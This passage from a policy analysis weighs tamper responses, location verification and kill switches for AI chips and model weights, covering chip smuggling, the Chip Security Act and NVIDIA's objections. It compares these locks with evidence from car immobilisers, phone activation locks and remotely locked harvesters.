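| Safety | No direct danger to people | Possible injury to staff, carriers or rescuers |
| Reversibility | The owner can recover if the keys exist elsewhere and the maker can restore the chip's identity | None |
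| After a false alarm | A machine is out of service for a time | The owner has lost the chip |
| What the thief is denied | Weights and trusted status | Weights and computing power |

Disabling a chip electronically avoids most of the danger to people, but the owner still loses a chip in a false alarm. If only the model's weights need protecting, erasure looks like the better choice, because the owner usually has another copy and doesn't need to wreck the hardware. Destruction makes more sense when the owner wants to keep the thief from using the chips themselves, or when the attacker has an excellent laboratory.

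### False alarms

Petrie and Aarne include "infrequent false positives" among their design goals but don't set a rate. Suppose a company has 100,000 sealed chips worth $30,000 each, and each chip has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each year. If every false alarm destroyed a chip, the company would expect to lose 100 chips a year, worth $3 million, or 0.1% of the value of its hardware. That is well below the 1–2% extra cost that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would tolerate in ordinary circumstances.

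The average leaves out the worst case, in which many alarms go off together. An earthquake, a cooling failure or a faulty batch of sensors could set off alarms across a whole hall. A saboteur could also trigger them on purpose, and if the alarms permanently disable the chips, minor damage to the enclosures would be enough to ruin them. Erasing keys limits the harm in all these cases if the owner can reload them. RAND's recommendations for SL5 include storage with no back-up way to recover lost keys, which keeps thieves out but would make a false alarm much more damaging.

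### When soldiers seize the data centre

Suppose an army takes over a data centre where every rack has a working tamper response, and opens a running rack. The tamper response erases the weights and keys in that rack, leaving the army with an encrypted file and hardware that cannot get keys from any key service. If the developer has the model and its keys elsewhere, it loses very little, perhaps only the training progress since the last saved copy.

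But the soldiers don't have to open anything at first. The sensors don't react to new people using the normal controls, only to a break-in, so the army can keep querying the model until the power is cut, the licence expires or a remote command stops it.

The army also has many enclosures to practise on, and opening one running rack without triggering the tamper response could be enough to copy the weights. But if the chips disable themselves permanently, the army would have to open nearly every enclosure this way to get their computing power.

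If the tamper response only erases keys, an army that seizes a data center may be able to use the chips for other models. Even if the response destroys the chips, the army keeps the building, the power supply and the cooling equipment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that export rules could require a tamper response in case a host country seizes chips, which could include wiping data that a chip needs to start. It cites a provision of the American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework.

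Cutting the power erases the unencrypted weights from memory without a sensor, so the owner's staff could protect the weights by switching the machines off, provided the key service does not unlock them afterward. Secrets that survive without power, such as the private key for signing attestation reports, are in greater danger. If the sensors lose power too, an attacker can open the enclosure undetected and take that key. The attacker could then forge reports, which physical attacks on TEEs have already made possible.

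Sealed devices often have a battery to keep the sensors running. The battery limits the temperatures the device can withstand and how long it can be stored, and Immler, Obermaier and colleagues write that the drawbacks of batteries often discourage people from using such enclosures. Another approach derives the key from the physical properties of the enclosure each time the device starts. There is no stored key to steal while the power is off, and damage to the enclosure prevents the device from deriving the key again. However, deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine, so Petrie and Aarne suggest adding active sensors.

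Permanently disabling a chip after a power cut is harder, because doing so may need energy. The 2024 memo suggests a fail-safe that acts when power is lost. It would work even if a thief waited for the battery to run down, but it would also disable chips whose batteries ran down in the owner's warehouse.

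## Remote kill switches and location checks on exported chips

An expired licence stops a chip even if nobody knows where the chip is. Most of the political argument over exported chips concerns location checks and kill switches, which people often confuse. Of the two, only a kill switch takes away the benefit of a smuggled chip. A location check on its own leaves the chip running and mainly helps investigators catch and punish the smuggler, although a government could use the results to decide which chips to disable.

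As of 5 December 2026, American law requires neither kill switches nor location checks in chips. It relies on export licences. A rule of 16 November requires a licence for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may soon pass as part of the annual defence bill, would require some means of detecting diversion but not a kill switch. NVIDIA offers optional software that can indicate where a customer's chips are, and says its chips contain no kill switch.

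### The scale of smuggling

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. In the article, Tavenner interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He explains that prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Researchers at CNAS and at Epoch AI, a research group, have built statistical models to estimate the total.

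The answer depends heavily on how much smuggling stays hidden. If investigators know of $D$ chips and a share $h$ of all smuggled chips remains undetected, the total is

$$\frac{D}{1-h}$$

Feldgoise gives 50% and 90% as examples of what the hidden share might be, which would make the total two or ten times the known number. The estimate of 450,000 could therefore be much too high or much too low. An earlier estimate for 2024 alone was 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, an AI-risk advocacy group.

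The largest case so far involves Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers. On 19 March 2026 the authorities arrested its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two colleagues. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British research institute BISI, values the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion. The men are accused of sending servers with NVIDIA chips to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025, using false documents and dummy equipment to get through audits. A few days later, an FBI investigation of a separate scheme led to three more arrests over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million.

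Other routes involve less obvious buyers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted chips to China, including some bought by universities. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a Bloomberg investigation that found more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, had reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

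NVIDIA's position on chip smuggling has changed. In 2025, according to CyberScoop, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". When he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, he accepted that smuggling was happening. He called the supply chain "complicated and vast", with leaks along the way, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

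Senators also asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore suspected of diverting them to China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found his answers evasive. Huang said he hadn't known of any diversion by Megaspeed at the time and couldn't be held accountable for his customers' resales. NVIDIA reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other NVIDIA customers. Refusing to sell to a suspect buyer may therefore achieve little if a chipmaker can't track its chips after the first sale.

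The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export rules, currently looks for diverted chips using trade records, intelligence, tips and inspections abroad. American authorities have also hidden trackers in some shipments, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can show where a crate went, but it stops being useful if somebody unpacks the servers and leaves the tracker behind.

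### Measuring distance by signal delay

A location check in the chip would continue to work after delivery. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures the delay. If the round trip takes time $t$ and signals travel at speed $v$, the distance $d$ between them can be at most

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore by fibre. Radio signals travel faster, so a cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which reduces the minimum to 30 milliseconds.

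A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. This is the main advantage over satellite positioning, in which the receiver calculates its position from radio signals that somebody can imitate. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, the policy institute IAPS judges signal timing harder to falsify than GPS and less precise, but good enough for enforcing export rules. The CAIS Action Fund puts the precision at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). A signal in fibre covers that distance and back in 0.8 milliseconds, so this precision requires a server fairly close to the chip and a network with little extra delay.

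The server must also verify that the reply came from the right chip and not from another computer nearby. The chip therefore signs its reply with a private key, as it does in remote attestation. NVIDIA's data-centre chips already support attestation, so supporters of location checks think a software update would be enough.

A quick reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly. Suppose a chip is in its approved data centre, 50 kilometres from the server, but its reply takes 5 milliseconds because the network uses a roundabout route. The check then shows only that the chip is within 500 kilometres. If a forbidden country begins 300 kilometres from the server, the check can't rule out that the chip is there. More servers or a better connection could narrow the range enough to do so. A chip that doesn't reply at all could be in a smuggler's warehouse, switched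 off for repairs or in a data centre that is deliberately isolated from the internet.

### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's October 2026 study, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared signal timing with two other kinds of automatic positioning, GPS and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. It also covered inventory management software and inspections in person, by mail and by video.

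The study required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Feldgoise's account in Tavenner, only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. The study recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate the cost of each of the two qualifying methods and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing system. This is plausible because every visit costs money, while an automatic check costs very little to repeat once the system exists. CSET concluded that a timing system supplemented by a few physical inspections would probably be most effective.

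The result holds in 10 million scenarios, so it doesn't depend on one lucky choice of numbers. But the scenarios are calculated from assumptions, and no government has yet tried such a system on smugglers trying to defeat it. Feldgoise says that signal timing has "serious limitations", and that the extra cost of evading it would deter some smuggling, though nobody can know how much. He doesn't expect any method to stop smuggling completely, and the aim is to detect large smuggling rings and break them up.

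One weakness is the private key stored on the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an attacker with physical access might extract it, and the server could then not reliably tell which machine was answering. They propose identifying each GPU by physical quirks of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of the GPUs it had seen before, but only in small-scale tests. Extracting the keys from thousands of chips would be slow, unless the same flaw exposed all the keys.

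Physical inspections have weaknesses too. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, auditors accepted dummy equipment as real servers. Besides counting machines, an inspector would need to confirm the identity of the chips inside, perhaps by having each one sign a message during the visit.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Suppliers could ship chips without a licence to Megaspeed, which McGuire calls a Chinese shell company, because on paper it was based in Singapore. Any of those chips that stayed in Singapore would have passed every location check. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by banning Chinese companies from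 renting large numbers of chips they are not allowed to buy.

Some advanced chips can also be in China legally, because the US government still allows some sales there of NVIDIA's H200, an older type than Blackwell, under detailed conditions. Researchers at CNAS, cited by Lawfare, think these conditions will be hard to verify because buyers can pass the chips on once they are in the country. A location check accurate to 80 kilometres couldn't distinguish an approved company from a military laboratory in the same city.

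### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. It would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Companies with export licences would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

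The first version of the bill also required the Secretary of Commerce to study further measures, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and to mandate any he found appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* took this to cover slowing chips down or fitting a kill switch. On that reading, which is a fair one, the bill made kill switches a subject for official study without directly ordering their use.

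The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro arrests. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Bill Huizenga's office, gave the result as 42–0. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsors the bill in the House. On 28 June he filed an updated text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

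| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirements | 180 days | One year |
| How to check for diversion | Location verification built into the product | Site audits, statements by trusted companies, signal timing or other reliable means |
| Deadline for studying further measures | One year | Two years |
| If the Secretary finds a further measure appropriate | Must require it | May require it |
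| Changing how illegally acquired chips work | A named subject of the study | No longer named |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Nothing in the Act "directs" the Secretary to require one |

The last row is the important one for benefit denial. Nothing in the June text may be construed to direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area.) This clause does not ban the Secretary from requiring these mechanisms, so the CAIS Action Fund goes too far when it describes the Act as explicitly forbidding them.

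The difference could matter later, because the June text lets the Secretary require "enhanced" security mechanisms after the two-year study. That study covers any method he considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of the chips, and a future Secretary might argue that this includes a kill switch. Opponents could reply that Congress mentioned kill switches only to make clear that it wasn't asking for them, and a court might agree. Congress could rule them out by writing that the Secretary may not require them.

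The text doesn't direct the Secretary to require physical changes to chips, and it covers only exported products designed or marketed for data centres. The Secretary may vary the requirements by region and by company, keep a register of where chips are and who uses them, and waive the rules if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness. The register is optional, although a location check is much less useful to investigators who don't know where a chip is supposed to be.

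Isolated data centres could comply through audits instead of signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise visits, so a dishonest company might have time to move equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case make the objection more persuasive.

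The text is better suited to the uncertainty of signal timing. It allows a rule requiring companies, after a reasonable time to repair the mechanism, to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination. A slow network would lead to a repair or an enquiry while the chip kept working.

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November, the Chip Security Act was still one of three chip bills competing for a place in the defence package. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the full text within days.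 The Chip Security Act is very probably one of the three bills he agreed to attach. Until the final text is out, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure that the clause on kill switches has survived unchanged.

### The quarrel over kill switches

Before Cotton introduced his bill, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, argued for disabling smuggled chips. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he was planning legislation under which regulators would track exported chips, and chips without a proper export licence would not start up. He said much of the technology needed for tracking was already in NVIDIA's products. The startup restriction is closer to offline licensing than to a remote command, since the chip would need permission before it could work.

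NVIDIA rejected such ideas in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company called backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who found the way in could disable equipment all over the world. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. It also listed uses of its processors, including hospital scanners, air-traffic radar systems, self-driving cars and casino machines.

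The post's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the American government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government could decrypt them by getting copies of the keys. Researchers found flaws in the design, the public distrusted the chip, and the government eventually abandoned it.

The Clipper comparison is a good argument against kill switches, because in both cases a secret outside the owner's control gives somebody power over every device and becomes an attractive target. However, the Clipper keys exposed private messages, while a kill switch would stop machines without revealing what was on them. NVIDIA's list of hospital scanners and casino machines is a less convincing objection to the Chip Security Act, because the Act covers only chips for data centres.

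The comparison is weaker still for location checks. The CAIS Action Fund answers that a timing check doesn't disable a chip or reveal what work it is doing, so a chip moved to another country would keep working as before. Chipmakers could add the check with a software update, and companies would hold the location data and alert the government only if they had evidence of diversion or tampering. The group also quotes NVIDIA's statement that optional software under the user's control isn't a hardware backdoor.

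User control over the software helps the supporters' case less than they suggest. It reassures an honest customer, but it also lets a smuggler switch the software off. The software would help enforcement only if regulators treated a failure to report as a reason to investigate. It would then no longer be optional in any meaningful sense, and it still wouldn't be a kill switch.

NVIDIA sells something similar. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate what country a chip is in. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't comment on whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

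In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November, in the same article quoted above, that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to a request to confirm it.

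Foster is a co-sponsor of the bill and has a reason to make the company's position look inconsistent, but other evidence supports him. The CAIS Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and reports working prototypes on H100 chips. Location verification is therefore probably feasible, at least on a small scale. The industry can still fairly object that nobody has run such a system on millions of chips owned by thousands of companies. Foster's account is also about tracking, so it is not evidence that NVIDIA thinks it could build a safe kill switch.

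### China's complaint

In July 2025, before NVIDIA published its refusal, Chinese authorities summoned the company over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. NVIDIA denies that any of its chips has a backdoor. CSIS asks whether measures like those in the Chip Security Act will preserve global trust in American technology. The summons suggests that even a suspicion of hidden controls can damage that trust.

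China may have had other motives, since the government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But a customer has no easy way to check NVIDIA's denial. A modern GPU has tens of billions of transistors, its firmware is secret, and a small disabling circuit could be hard to find. The suspicion also wasn't absurd, since American politicians were openly discussing controls inside exported chips at the time.

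NVIDIA therefore faced a complaint about hidden controls without getting the protection a real kill switch might provide. Adding one would confirm the suspicion, and the American government would then have to persuade buyers that it would use the switch only on smuggled chips, which is harder than denying that a switch exists. The open design proposed for flexHEG would let outsiders check what a control can do, but they would still have to trust the people who operate it.

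### Who would hold the disabling key

A chip with a kill switch must verify that a command is genuine, presumably by checking a digital signature, as a chip with a licence does. Whoever held the private signing key could then turn the chip off. No current bill specifies who should hold that key, because none requires a kill switch. The possible key holders differ in which thefts they could respond to and what damage they could do.

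| Holder of the key | Where it could help | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's owner | Burglary, or seizure of a data centre | No use when the owner is the smuggler |
| The chipmaker | Resale to a forbidden buyer | One stolen key could affect customers everywhere, and governments could order the maker to use it |
| The American government | Diversion that investigators have confirmed | Other countries would fear its use as political pressure |
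| Several governments, all of which must agree | Diversion that every holder wants to stop | A country that profits from the smuggling could refuse |

The least controversial option is to let owners hold the keys to their own chips. If an army seized a data centre, the owner could disable the chips from abroad, much as people lock a stolen phone. NVIDIA's objection to outside control wouldn't apply, because the company accepts optional features that the user controls. But an owner who intends to smuggle the chips would never send the command, so owner-held keys wouldn't prevent diversion, which is how most chips go missing.

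For diverted chips, someone other than the buyer has to hold the key, and the worst danger is then that someone steals it. A thief could use a stolen licence-signing key to keep smuggled chips running, or a stolen kill-switch key to shut down lawful ones, perhaps during a war. The victims might include American companies. The June text doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, but chipmakers would probably prefer to make one design for all customers, which would put the circuit in American data centres too.

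Giving each batch of chips its own key and requiring several signatures, as Petrie suggests for licences, would help here too. Each precaution makes the switch slower or more complicated to use. That matters little when investigators have spent months tracing a shipment, but it could matter a great deal when soldiers are already in the building.

Mistakes could be costly even if nobody steals anything. Suppose that a country has imported a million chips, that 20,000 of them are later diverted, and that a location check flags 95% of the diverted chips but also 1% of the others. All these figures are invented. The check would flag

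$$0.95 \times 20{,}000 + 0.01 \times 980{,}000 = 28{,}800$$

chips, of which 9,800, or about a third, would still belong to lawful users. Investigators would be delighted with a list on which two chips in three really were missing. If the same list triggered a kill command automatically, thousands of innocent customers would lose their chips. A location check can be good enough to start an enquiry without being nearly good enough to disable anything.

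A person could review the evidence before sending the shutdown command, and a reversible switch would limit the harm if the reviewer made a mistake. Neither safeguard helps much if the mistake shuts down a hospital's computers in the middle of the night. Waiting for the review also gives a smuggler more time to use the chips.

Kill switches also create a risk of deliberate pressure on allies. Countries that buy large numbers of American chips would depend on Washington's continued goodwill for their banks, research laboratories and perhaps their armed forces. In a dispute over trade or military spending, the ability to disable those chips would give the United States leverage even if it never sent a command. Smuggling routes also run through friendly countries. The November licensing rule covers Singapore and Malaysia, so a switch meant for smugglers would be fitted to the chips of many lawful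 buyers there. Requiring the host country's signature on shutdown commands would protect those buyers from pressure, but it would also let a government that tolerates smuggling block them.

A remote switch may work badly against smugglers, because the command has to reach the chip and a buyer who expects it has every reason to keep the chip off the internet. Training a model doesn't require an outside connection, but selling its answers to the public generally does, so the switch would inconvenience a commercial user more than a secret military project. It would have the most power over lawful buyers, such as foreign cloud companies whose business depends on being connected.

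A chip could be designed to stop working when it receives no signal, which would remove the advantage of keeping it offline. This is in effect offline licensing, and the power to refuse a licence raises the same worries as a kill switch about stolen keys, mistakes and pressure on allies. But a lawful customer who is refused a new licence has the time left on the current one to object or find another supplier, whereas a kill command can take effect at once.

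## What locks did to the theft of cars, phones and machines

No government has yet tried a kill switch or an expiring licence against people who smuggle AI chips. But manufacturers have fitted similar locks to cars, phones and farm machinery for years, and thieves have had time to respond.

### Immobilisers in Dutch cars

An engine immobiliser cuts a car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition. This prevents hot-wiring, which used to be a common way to steal cars. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring immobilisers in all new cars sold from October 1998. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

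Comparing total car theft before and after the rule would be misleading. Theft had surged in the early 1990s, which may be why the EU acted, and thieves treat new cars differently from old ones anyway. The economists van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, got around this by using the fact that the rule depended on when a car was made and not on how likely thieves were to take it. They had Dutch records of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008 and studied 24 common models, each of which got the immobiliser as standard at some point between 1995 and 1998. For each group of cars of the same model and age in a given year, they estimated

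$$\ln(y) = \beta I + \alpha_{\text{year}} + \alpha_{\text{age}} + \alpha_{\text{model}} + \alpha_{\text{made}}$$

where $y$ is the theft rate and $I$ is the share of the cars with a standard immobiliser. The $\alpha$ terms allow for differences between calendar years, ages, models and years of manufacture, so $\beta$ should capture only the effect of the device.

Van Ours and Vollaard estimated $\beta$ at −0.72 and read this as a 72% fall. Reading the coefficient as a percentage is accurate only for small changes. The exact change is $e^{-0.72}-1$, a fall of about 51%. The raw figures are consistent with the smaller fall, with 3.89 thefts a year per thousand cars without the device and 1.87 per thousand with it.

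Part of this gap exists because thieves moved to older cars. When van Ours and Vollaard allowed for that, the theft rate for cars with an immobiliser was about 37% lower than it would otherwise have been (again converting exactly), and the rate for older cars of the same models was about 30% higher. The second figure is imprecise, as the data are compatible with anything from almost no displacement to a rise of about two-thirds. *The engine immobiliser* (2016), the version published in the Economic Journal, reports a net fall in car theft of 40%. By its calculation, preventing one theft requires fitting the device to 34 cars at €50 each. The total of €1,700 is well below the €5,000 to €12,000 that a vehicle theft costs society, according to studies cited in the working paper.

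This is unusually good evidence for a security measure, because the rule forced the device on careful and careless owners alike.

### What car thieves did instead

A thief can't see an immobiliser from the pavement but can often guess whether a car has one. Dutch number plates reveal a car's age, and some models changed shape when the device became standard. The Peugeot 205, for example, never had it as standard, and its successor, the 206, arrived in 1998. When thieves switched to cars without immobilisers, they seem to have switched less to those made just before the change than to older ones, perhaps because the newer ones looked like protected cars.

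Some thieves stole the keys from homes, showrooms, changing rooms and jackets in restaurants. Others hauled cars away on flatbed trucks. Van Ours and Vollaard cite anecdotal evidence that only a minority switched to these methods, and they found no sign of a shift to motorcycles, whose theft rate was falling throughout. Thieves took about ten years to find a way to defeat the immobiliser itself, and the method required technical knowledge that a casual thief wouldn't have.

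The benefit varied greatly between types of car. These are the exact equivalents of the published estimates:

| Type of car | Fall in theft rate |
|---|---|
| City car | 49% |
| Economy | 53% |
| Compact | 29% |
| Mid-size | 27% |
| Executive | 15% (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |

Joyriders and people who needed a ride home tended to take cheap cars from the street, and many of them gave up once cars had immobilisers. Thieves who stole cars to sell or strip for parts preferred expensive ones. Before immobilisers, they took new executive cars at about four times the rate of new city cars. The expensive cars that most needed protection therefore benefited least from immobilisers.

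### Hidden trackers

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets police find the car after a theft. It doesn't stop the engine, and nothing on the outside shows that a car has it. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, point out that a visible lock may send the thief to the neighbour's car. A hidden tracker may protect the neighbour's car too, because the thief can't tell which car has one.

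*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that car theft had fallen by 50% in Boston since LoJack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. LoJack may not account for all of the drop, but Ayres and Levitt found that other crimes didn't change appreciably, so a general fall in crime is an unlikely explanation. Owners who bought the device got less than a tenth of the total benefit, so too few people had a reason to buy it.

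The protection depends on thieves not knowing which cars have trackers. If a carmaker announced that it had put trackers in one model, thieves could steal other models instead, and displacement would return.

### Phone locks from 2013 to 2016

In September 2013, Apple introduced Activation Lock for the iPhone, which lets an owner make a lost phone unusable to anyone without the owner's password. Owners had to turn it on at first, but from September 2014 it was on by default. A California law that took effect in July 2015 required new phones to have such a lock on by default. *Smartphone thieves, meet California's kill switch* (Kopytoff, 2014) reported the law's signing.

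Officials soon announced large falls in theft. Inquirer's *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London* reports that, from January 2013 to December 2014, phone robberies fell by 16% in New York and 27% in San Francisco. Robberies of iPhones, which got the lock first, fell by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco. In London, thefts of smartphones from people fell by 40% in a year. Consumer Reports, quoted by eWeek, estimated that phone thefts across the United States fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014, still above the 1.6 million of 2012.

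It is harder to say how much of this the locks caused, because something else was also reducing crime in San Francisco. *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* (2015) reports that robberies and thefts of every kind fell by 22% there over the same period. That total includes phones, so other thefts must have fallen by less, but if phones made up half of it, the rest still fell by 17%.

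iPhone thefts fell faster than phone thefts as a whole in both American cities, which does point to the lock. It could also mean that thieves switched to other phones. New York's attorney general published a chart in June 2014 showing thefts of Samsung phones rising while iPhone thefts fell, and the San Francisco figures were similar, at plus 12% and minus 38%. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) objected that the chart gave percentages without the numbers behind them. If thieves had taken 1,000 iPhones and 200 Samsungs the year before (invented figures), they would have taken 380 fewer iPhones and only 24 more Samsungs. Displacement on that scale would hardly have reduced the benefit.

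The Wall Street Journal looked at four cities and found a less consistent pattern. 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* gives the Journal's figures for three of them, with iPhone thefts down 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin but up 32% in Seattle. DeGrasse's *Does the kill switch work?* reports that almost two years after the lock appeared, monthly thefts were well down in San Francisco and Oakland but about the same as at the start in Austin and Seattle. The lock should work the same way in every city, so the local differences must have other causes. DeGrasse suggests that the results were weak because disabled phones still had value as parts and thieves knew that many owners hadn't turned the lock on.

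Compulsory locks should have dealt with the second problem. In San Francisco, smartphone robberies fell another 22% from 2015 to 2016, to half their 2013 level, according to ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law* (2017). That fits the theory, but these figures have no comparison group like the one in the Dutch study. The phone locks probably reduced theft, but nobody has measured well by how much.

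### London's stolen phones

London recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, a decade after activation locks became standard on iPhones. The city's mayor values the trade in stolen phones at £50 million a year. If the phones sell for that much in total, the average for the 71,867 offences in 2025 is about £700 each, which is surprisingly high for a locked phone.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) describes how thieves still make money. Middlemen unlock phones or break them up for parts, and organised gangs smuggle them abroad. Export helps because a block on a phone reported stolen works only on mobile networks that enforce it. Officers have also found phones wrapped in foil, which blocks tracking signals. A smuggler can similarly block a kill command by keeping the chip offline.

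As phone security has improved, criminals have increasingly tried to trick owners into giving up the passwords that unlock their stolen phones. They contact the owners on other devices, pretending to be a trusted organisation, and sometimes threaten them.

iPhone theft in London fell 18% over a year, and police call data sharing with Apple a significant reason, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026). Apple and the police now share data on what happens to stolen phones, including whether they reconnect to a network. Apple also strengthened security on its devices worldwide earlier in 2026.

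Thefts of all phones fell by about as much, from 49,136 in the first eight months of 2025 to 39,793 in the same months of 2026. iPhones are a large part of that total and the periods differ, so Apple's measures may still have helped, but their effect can't be isolated from these figures. The police were also unusually active. *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft* (Tahir, 2026) reports that they broke up a gang behind 40% of the offences, and CBS News' *London police use tech to tackle masked phone snatchers* reports that they credit a dedicated task force for the fall. In September alone they arrested more than 700 people. Punishment was therefore working alongside denial, and their effects can't be separated in the London figures.

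### Harvesters from Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian soldiers emptied a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, a Ukrainian city they had occupied since early March. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, put the haul at 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. The soldiers sent some of them more than 700 miles to a village in Chechnya, and the dealer's side tracked the journey by GPS. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters, they found that somebody had locked them remotely.

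CNN's account of the lock rests on one unnamed contact in Melitopol. DW adds some support from the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose machines the soldiers also took. The company said remote locking had stopped the machines from working.

The lock kept the soldiers from harvesting with the machines, at least at first, but it didn't deter the theft. The soldiers apparently learned of the lock only in Chechnya, after paying to move the machines there. The dealer didn't get anything back. CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock, and could make some money from spare parts in any case.

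Some experts told DW that hackers could still unlock the software. American farmers had already used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around the company's restrictions on repairs. Lawful owners who resent a lock can create a market for ways around it, and thieves can use that market too. Buyers of licensed AI chips could have the same complaint as the farmers, and would have far more money to spend on getting around the locks.

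### When the thief is a government

The immobiliser rule covered every new car. Van Ours and Vollaard suspect that an optional device would have achieved less, because thieves could have kept finding unprotected new cars for longer. They estimate that replacing nearly all the cars on the road takes about 25 years. AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner, so a rule covering all new chips would reduce the unprotected stock faster, provided it also bound rival manufacturers. Uniform coverage matters even more for models. A thief who finds an unprotected car gets only that car, but a state that steals one badly protected model may not need any others of similar ability, however well protected they are.

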